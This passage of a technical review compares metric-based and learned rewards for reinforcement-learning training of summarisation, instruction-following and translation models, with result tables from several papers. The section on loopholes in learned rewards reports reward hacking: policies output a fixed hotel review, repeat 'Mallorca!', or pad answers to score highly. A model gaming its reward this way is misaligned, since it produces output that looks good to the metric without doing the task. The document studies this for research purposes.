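Böhm, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*, trained a reward network on human ratings of 2,500 news summaries. The network scores a summary against the article, so it needs no reference summary. People rated summaries from a policy trained on this reward higher than those from supervised systems and from policies trained on ROUGE.

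Scialom and colleagues built their reward from questions. A program hides a name in a sentence from the article, and a question-answering network tries to recover the name from the summary alone. The QA F1 score measures how well its answers match the hidden names, and QA confidence is the probability it gives to the correct ones. A regression on half of the 2017 human ratings set the weights:

$$r = 0.86\;\text{ROUGE-L} + 2.27\;\text{QA confidence} + 0.64\;\text{QA F1}$$

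They trained summarisers on CNN and Daily Mail articles, using a greedy baseline and including some cross-entropy in the loss. Three English speakers then rated summaries of 50 articles.

| Training | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 37.44 | 7.07 | 5.82 |
| ROUGE-L reward | 41.60 | 2.14 | 5.48 |
| All three parts, equal weights | 38.33 | 5.94 | 6.34 |
| All three parts, learned weights | 37.94 | 6.96 | 6.21 |
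| Learned weights, plus unlabelled test articles | 37.96 | 6.89 | 6.80 |

Training on ROUGE-L made the summaries almost unreadable, as it had in 2017 with a different summariser. The question-answering rewards improved relevance, and with the learned weights they hardly changed readability. Because the questions need no reference summary, the policy could also train on the articles it would later summarise, which raised relevance further.

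The settings Scialom and colleagues used don't support their conclusion that their reward keeps summaries readable without cross-entropy. They gave the reward and cross-entropy equal weight, whereas the mixed model of Paulus and colleagues gave cross-entropy a weight of only 0.0016. Scialom and colleagues also don't clearly state the weight for the ROUGE run, so a difference in the loss may explain part of the gap in readability. Their two question-answering runs are easier to compare because they used the same loss. In the run that weighted the parts of the reward equally, ROUGE-L made up a larger share of the reward, and readability was a full point lower.

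Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback*, asked people to compare pairs of summaries of Reddit posts and trained a reward model to predict their choices. They then trained a policy on this reward with PPO and a KL penalty. People preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter policy's summaries to the human-written references 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times as large.

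They also tested how far they could optimise each score before quality fell. They drew many summaries from a supervised model, kept the one with the highest score and asked people to judge it. Drawing more samples optimises the score harder. With ROUGE, quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than with the reward model. ROUGE also became less informative as the summaries improved. It matched people's preferences on about 57% of pairs from supervised models, but only about 50% of pairs from the policy trained on human preferences, no better than guessing.

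### BLEU as the reward for following instructions

Chang and colleagues then trained language models on BLEU. They took 50,000 prompts, mostly writing tasks, from Tulu 3, a public collection of instructions with answers. People had written 45% of these answers and language models the rest. The starting model answered every prompt, and the 5,000 prompts whose answers had the lowest BLEU scores became the training set. The researchers then trained with GRPO for one pass through this set, or 1,250 updates, sampling eight answers per prompt.

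The table averages scores on MT-Bench, two versions of ArenaHard, and WildBench. GPT-4.1 mini judged the answers. The Llama model first had an epoch of supervised training on the full pool because it could hardly respond to instructions otherwise.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| GRPO, random reward | 35.3 | 25.8 | – |
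| GRPO, BLEU | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| GRPO, 8-billion-parameter reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| Cross-entropy, one epoch | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| Cross-entropy, 1,250 updates | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |

Training on BLEU improved all three models by 3.1 to 10.3 points, and the results were always within 2.4 points of those from training on the reward model. Random rewards barely helped the larger Qwen model and harmed the smaller one, so the gains depended on the reward. BLEU was also faster, taking 0.8 milliseconds to score an answer in its fastest implementation, compared with 39 for the reward model.

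However, BLEU needs reference answers, and a model can be trained on those directly with cross-entropy. With the same number of updates, cross-entropy training scored higher than GRPO with a BLEU reward on both Qwen models and about the same on Llama. Chang and colleagues note that no comparison between such different methods is strictly fair. Still, the results show that BLEU can compete with a reward model, but they don't show that it makes better use of the references than supervised training does.

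Two of the paper's authors compared 120 pairs of answers from the 7-billion-parameter models without knowing which reward had produced them. One judged the BLEU-trained model's answer better or tied in 67.5% of cases. The other did so in 52.5%, and preferred the answer from the model trained with the reward model in the remaining 47.5%. Their agreement was only fair (Cohen's κ of 0.34). The comparison rules out a large loss of quality from using BLEU instead of the reward model, but it did not include the cross-entropy version.

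Chang and colleagues measured factual accuracy with VeriScore, which extracts individual claims from an answer, searches the web for evidence and uses a language model to check whether the evidence supports each claim. The F1 score combines precision and recall, as for the clinical notes, but recall here is the number of supported claims divided by the typical number of claims for the dataset, capped at 1. The table gives the scores for the 7-billion-parameter model.

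| Training | FreshQA | LongFact | AskHistorians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 45.0 | 81.6 | 51.4 |
| Reward model | 60.7 | 87.0 | 50.5 |
| BLEU | 60.5 | 89.0 | 54.2 |

BLEU scored highest on two datasets and nearly tied with the reward model on the third. VeriScore doesn't check whether an answer addresses the question, and its results are noisy. In one answer about the centenarian Kane Tanaka, it accepted the claim that she "lived through the Great Depression" but rejected the same claim when it was repeated with "has lived".

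### A small learned reward for long answers

Li, Chang and colleagues (2025) reached a less favourable conclusion about overlap rewards in *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*. Their reward, PrefBERT, is a 150-million-parameter network that reads the reference and the generated answer together. It learned from 19,000 examples to predict a human-style quality rating from 1 to 5, which they rescaled to between 0 and 1.

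They used GRPO to train models that could already follow instructions. The prompts were questions from a Reddit forum, machine-written instructions, and writing tasks based on web documents. For comparison, they also trained on ROUGE-L, on BERTScore, which compares words by their meaning in context, and on a 3-billion-parameter reward model that doesn't use the reference. GPT-4 scored the answers to all test prompts. Four of the paper's authors rated answers to 150 of those prompts without knowing which model had written each one.

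| Training of the 3-billion-parameter model | GPT-4 score (out of 5) | People's rating 4 or 5 (%) | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 3.59 | 37.8 | 194 |
| Cross-entropy | 2.59 | 13.4 | 146 |
| ROUGE-L | 3.37 | 41.7 | 182 |
| BERTScore | 3.49 | 41.5 | 180 |
| PrefBERT | 3.98 | 51.0 | 258 |
| 3-billion-parameter reward model | 3.99 | 31.7 | 710 |

PrefBERT was the only reward that both GPT-4 and the human raters clearly favoured over no training. Its exact lead is uncertain because its rates of 55% to 60% on the three datasets are inconsistent with an overall rate of 51%. Training with the larger reward model led the policy to write longer and longer answers, up to the limit of 1,024 tokens, which GPT-4 scored highly but people disliked.

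The quality of the references probably explains much of the contrast with *BLEUBERI*. Here, cross-entropy training on the references made the model far worse, so many of them must have been worse than what it could already write. The Reddit answers, for example, are casual and sometimes wrong. Rewarding the model for resembling such texts does little to improve it. PrefBERT also uses the reference, but it has learned what a good answer looks like in general.

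### BLEU against COMET in translation

Some translation metrics are neural networks trained on professional translators' quality ratings. COMET compares a translation with the source and a reference, while COMETKiwi needs only the source. In *MT-R1-Zero*, Feng, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on about 13,000 Chinese–English examples, using BLEU, COMETKiwi or their sum as the reward. They used another learned metric, XCOMET, only for evaluation.

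| Reward | English–Chinese BLEU | COMETKiwi | XCOMET | Chinese–English BLEU | XCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 31.14 | 63.38 | 69.83 | 18.23 | 84.99 |
| BLEU | 40.11 | 64.57 | 70.21 | 23.56 | 82.12 |
| COMETKiwi | 23.07 | 72.07 | 79.37 | 16.62 | 86.07 |
| Sum of both | 40.97 | 69.43 | 76.36 | 23.98 | 86.17 |

Training on BLEU alone raised BLEU by nine points on English–Chinese but barely changed XCOMET, and it lowered XCOMET on Chinese–English. Supervised training on the same data gave higher XCOMET scores in both directions (74.29 and 84.80). Training on COMETKiwi had the opposite effect, lowering BLEU by eight points on English–Chinese. Training on the sum of the two rewards raised BLEU even more than training on BLEU alone and kept most of the COMETKiwi gain.

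These results support combining the two kinds of reward, but XCOMET and COMETKiwi are related and may miss the same errors, and no people judged the translations. Garcia-Estrada, Escolano and Fonallosa (2026) included a small human test in *Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT*. They trained two smaller translation models with GRPO, and the reward was the average of COMETKiwi and a measure of how close the translation's meaning is to the source. The training used no translated text, yet overlap with human references improved for all 13 target languages.

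Annotators compared 50 pairs of translations in each of four languages. In Traditional Chinese, where the overlap score had risen by 3.9 points, they preferred the trained model in 68% of cases and the original in 8%. In Turkish, Bengali and Polish, where the gains were 0.4 to 2.0 points, they had no significant preference. Learned rewards can therefore produce gains that readers notice, but small gains in an automatic score are still hard for readers to notice, as in Google's 2016 experiment.

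### Loopholes in learned rewards

A learned reward can fail in ways that BLEU can't. In *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) used minimum risk training to optimise translation models for several metrics, including BLEURT, a network trained on human ratings to compare a translation with a reference. On English–German, the BLEURT score rose by 15% while BLEU fell to zero. The model had stopped translating, and for 1,075 of the 3,003 test sentences it produced one of two nearly identical German texts praising a hotel's location and staff.

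BLEURT gives this text a score of 0.87 when the reference is "123" and 0.83 when it is "May the sunshine always be with you." Yan and colleagues found many hotel reviews in the translation data, which made such sentences easy for the model to produce. They suspect that BLEURT learned to give them high scores because its own training data came from the same source. BARTScore, which rates a text by the probability another network assigns to it, led a German–English model to repeat "Mallorca!" over and over.

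Training on BLEURT caused no such collapse when the model translated into English, and training on COMET caused none on English–German, though it lowered BLEU by 15%. Training on BLEU left every English–German score unchanged. This is little evidence about whether BLEU can be exploited, because the policy learned nothing from that reward.

*Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation* (Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes three ways a learned reward comes to favour bad text. Errors in the human annotations can link a harmless feature to high ratings by accident. A feature may also correlate with quality in the training data without causing it. For example, if careful answers tend to be long, the reward may learn to favour length itself. Finally, the policy can move towards texts so unlike the training data that the reward's predictions become meaningless. The hotel review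 seems to fit this last case. A reward can predict held-out human ratings well and still have all three problems, because the held-out texts resemble the ones it learned from.

Stiennon and colleagues saw the same limit with their own reward model. Moderate optimisation improved the summaries, but with further optimisation people liked them less and less, even though the model's predicted preference kept rising.

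### Rewarding agreement among samples

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus Group Relative Policy Optimization for Text Generation*, dispense with both references and human ratings of the outputs. Their method samples several texts for one input and rewards each for its average similarity *u* to the group:

$$R(y_i) = \frac{1}{G} \sum_{j=1}^{G} u(y_i, y_j)$$

GRPO then uses these rewards in the usual way. The idea comes from minimum Bayes risk decoding, which generates many texts at test time and outputs the one most similar to the others. With 32 samples, this takes 1,024 comparisons per input. Consensus GRPO makes the comparisons during training, so the finished model generates only one text per input.

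With ROUGE-L as the similarity, the four candidate sentences from the first section would earn the following rewards, without any reference.

| Candidate | Average similarity to the group |
|---|---|
| A: the cat sat on a mat | 0.720 |
| C: the cat sat on the mat and the | 0.679 |
| B: the dog sat on the mat | 0.637 |
| D: a cat lay on a rug | 0.488 |

A now scores higher than both the false sentence and the one with the broken ending, because "cat" occurs in three candidates and "dog" in only one, and no other candidate has C's stray words. But if most of the samples had mentioned a dog, "dog" would have earned the higher reward. Rewarding consensus can therefore remove a policy's occasional mistakes, but it reinforces the common ones.

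Ichihara and colleagues used BLEURT as the similarity measure. For translation from English into Japanese, Chinese and German, the average COMET score of two language models rose from 0.616 to 0.719. Random rewards gave 0.638, and minimum Bayes risk decoding gave 0.711. On XSum summaries, ROUGE rose from 0.362 to 0.410 for a Llama model, but only from 0.231 to 0.247 for a Mistral model. They did not run a human evaluation.

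The reward is highest when all the samples are identical, regardless of content, so a policy that always wrote the hotel review would get the highest reward. These experiments had no KL penalty to keep the policy close to the starting model. The rising COMET scores suggest that the policies generally didn't collapse in this way, but the two smallest models tested on summaries got clearly worse.

### Why did BLEU work when ROUGE-L had failed?

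Chang and colleagues attribute their success to stronger starting models, good references and better training algorithms. Of these, they mainly varied the references. When they trained Qwen2.5-7B on the 1,000 hardest prompts, the original Tulu 3 answers led to an average benchmark score of 45.3, compared with 42.4 for Claude's answers and 34.6 for Gemini's long ones, which was barely above the starting model's 34.3. The choice of reference therefore mattered a great deal, but using five references together gave 44.2, no better than the best single one.

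They also tested prompt selection. Hard prompts led to a score of 45.3, random ones to 40.7 and easy ones to 33.4. Selection therefore accounts for about 40% of the gain, but it can't explain why the model didn't collapse, because random prompts also improved it.

The KL penalty is an unlikely explanation. Chang and colleagues don't report its weight, but Feng and colleagues trained on BLEU without any penalty, and their model still translated competently. Garcia-Estrada and colleagues varied the penalty's weight from 0 to 0.05 with their learned reward, and the results differed by at most 0.6 points. But they updated only a small set of added parameters, which may have kept the policy close to its starting point even without a penalty.

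Short training runs could hide problems that appear later. In Garcia-Estrada and colleagues' experiments, one model's score on Tibetan started at about 23 and rose three points at its best, but fell below 2 during a run of 10,000 steps. They blame the drop on GRPO's division by the spread of the samples' rewards, which had become tiny. *BLEUBERI* trained on BLEU for only 1,250 updates, so it doesn't show whether its gains would last in a longer run.

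The starting model is a plausible explanation, but the evidence for it is indirect. Li and colleagues trained a modern model on ROUGE-L, the reward that had ruined readability in 2017, and people rated its answers about as highly as the starting model's, although repeated word pairs increased from 4.7% to 8.6%. But the average reward rose by only 0.05 during training, so the policy may have stayed readable because it hadn't optimised ROUGE-L very far.

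The metric changed too, and in the 2018 storytelling experiment, training on ROUGE-L produced gibberish while training on BLEU didn't. Chang and colleagues' combination of BLEU and ROUGE-L, with five references, scored 41.6, compared with 44.2 for BLEU alone. They didn't train on ROUGE-L alone, which would have been the most direct test of whether the metric or the model made the difference.
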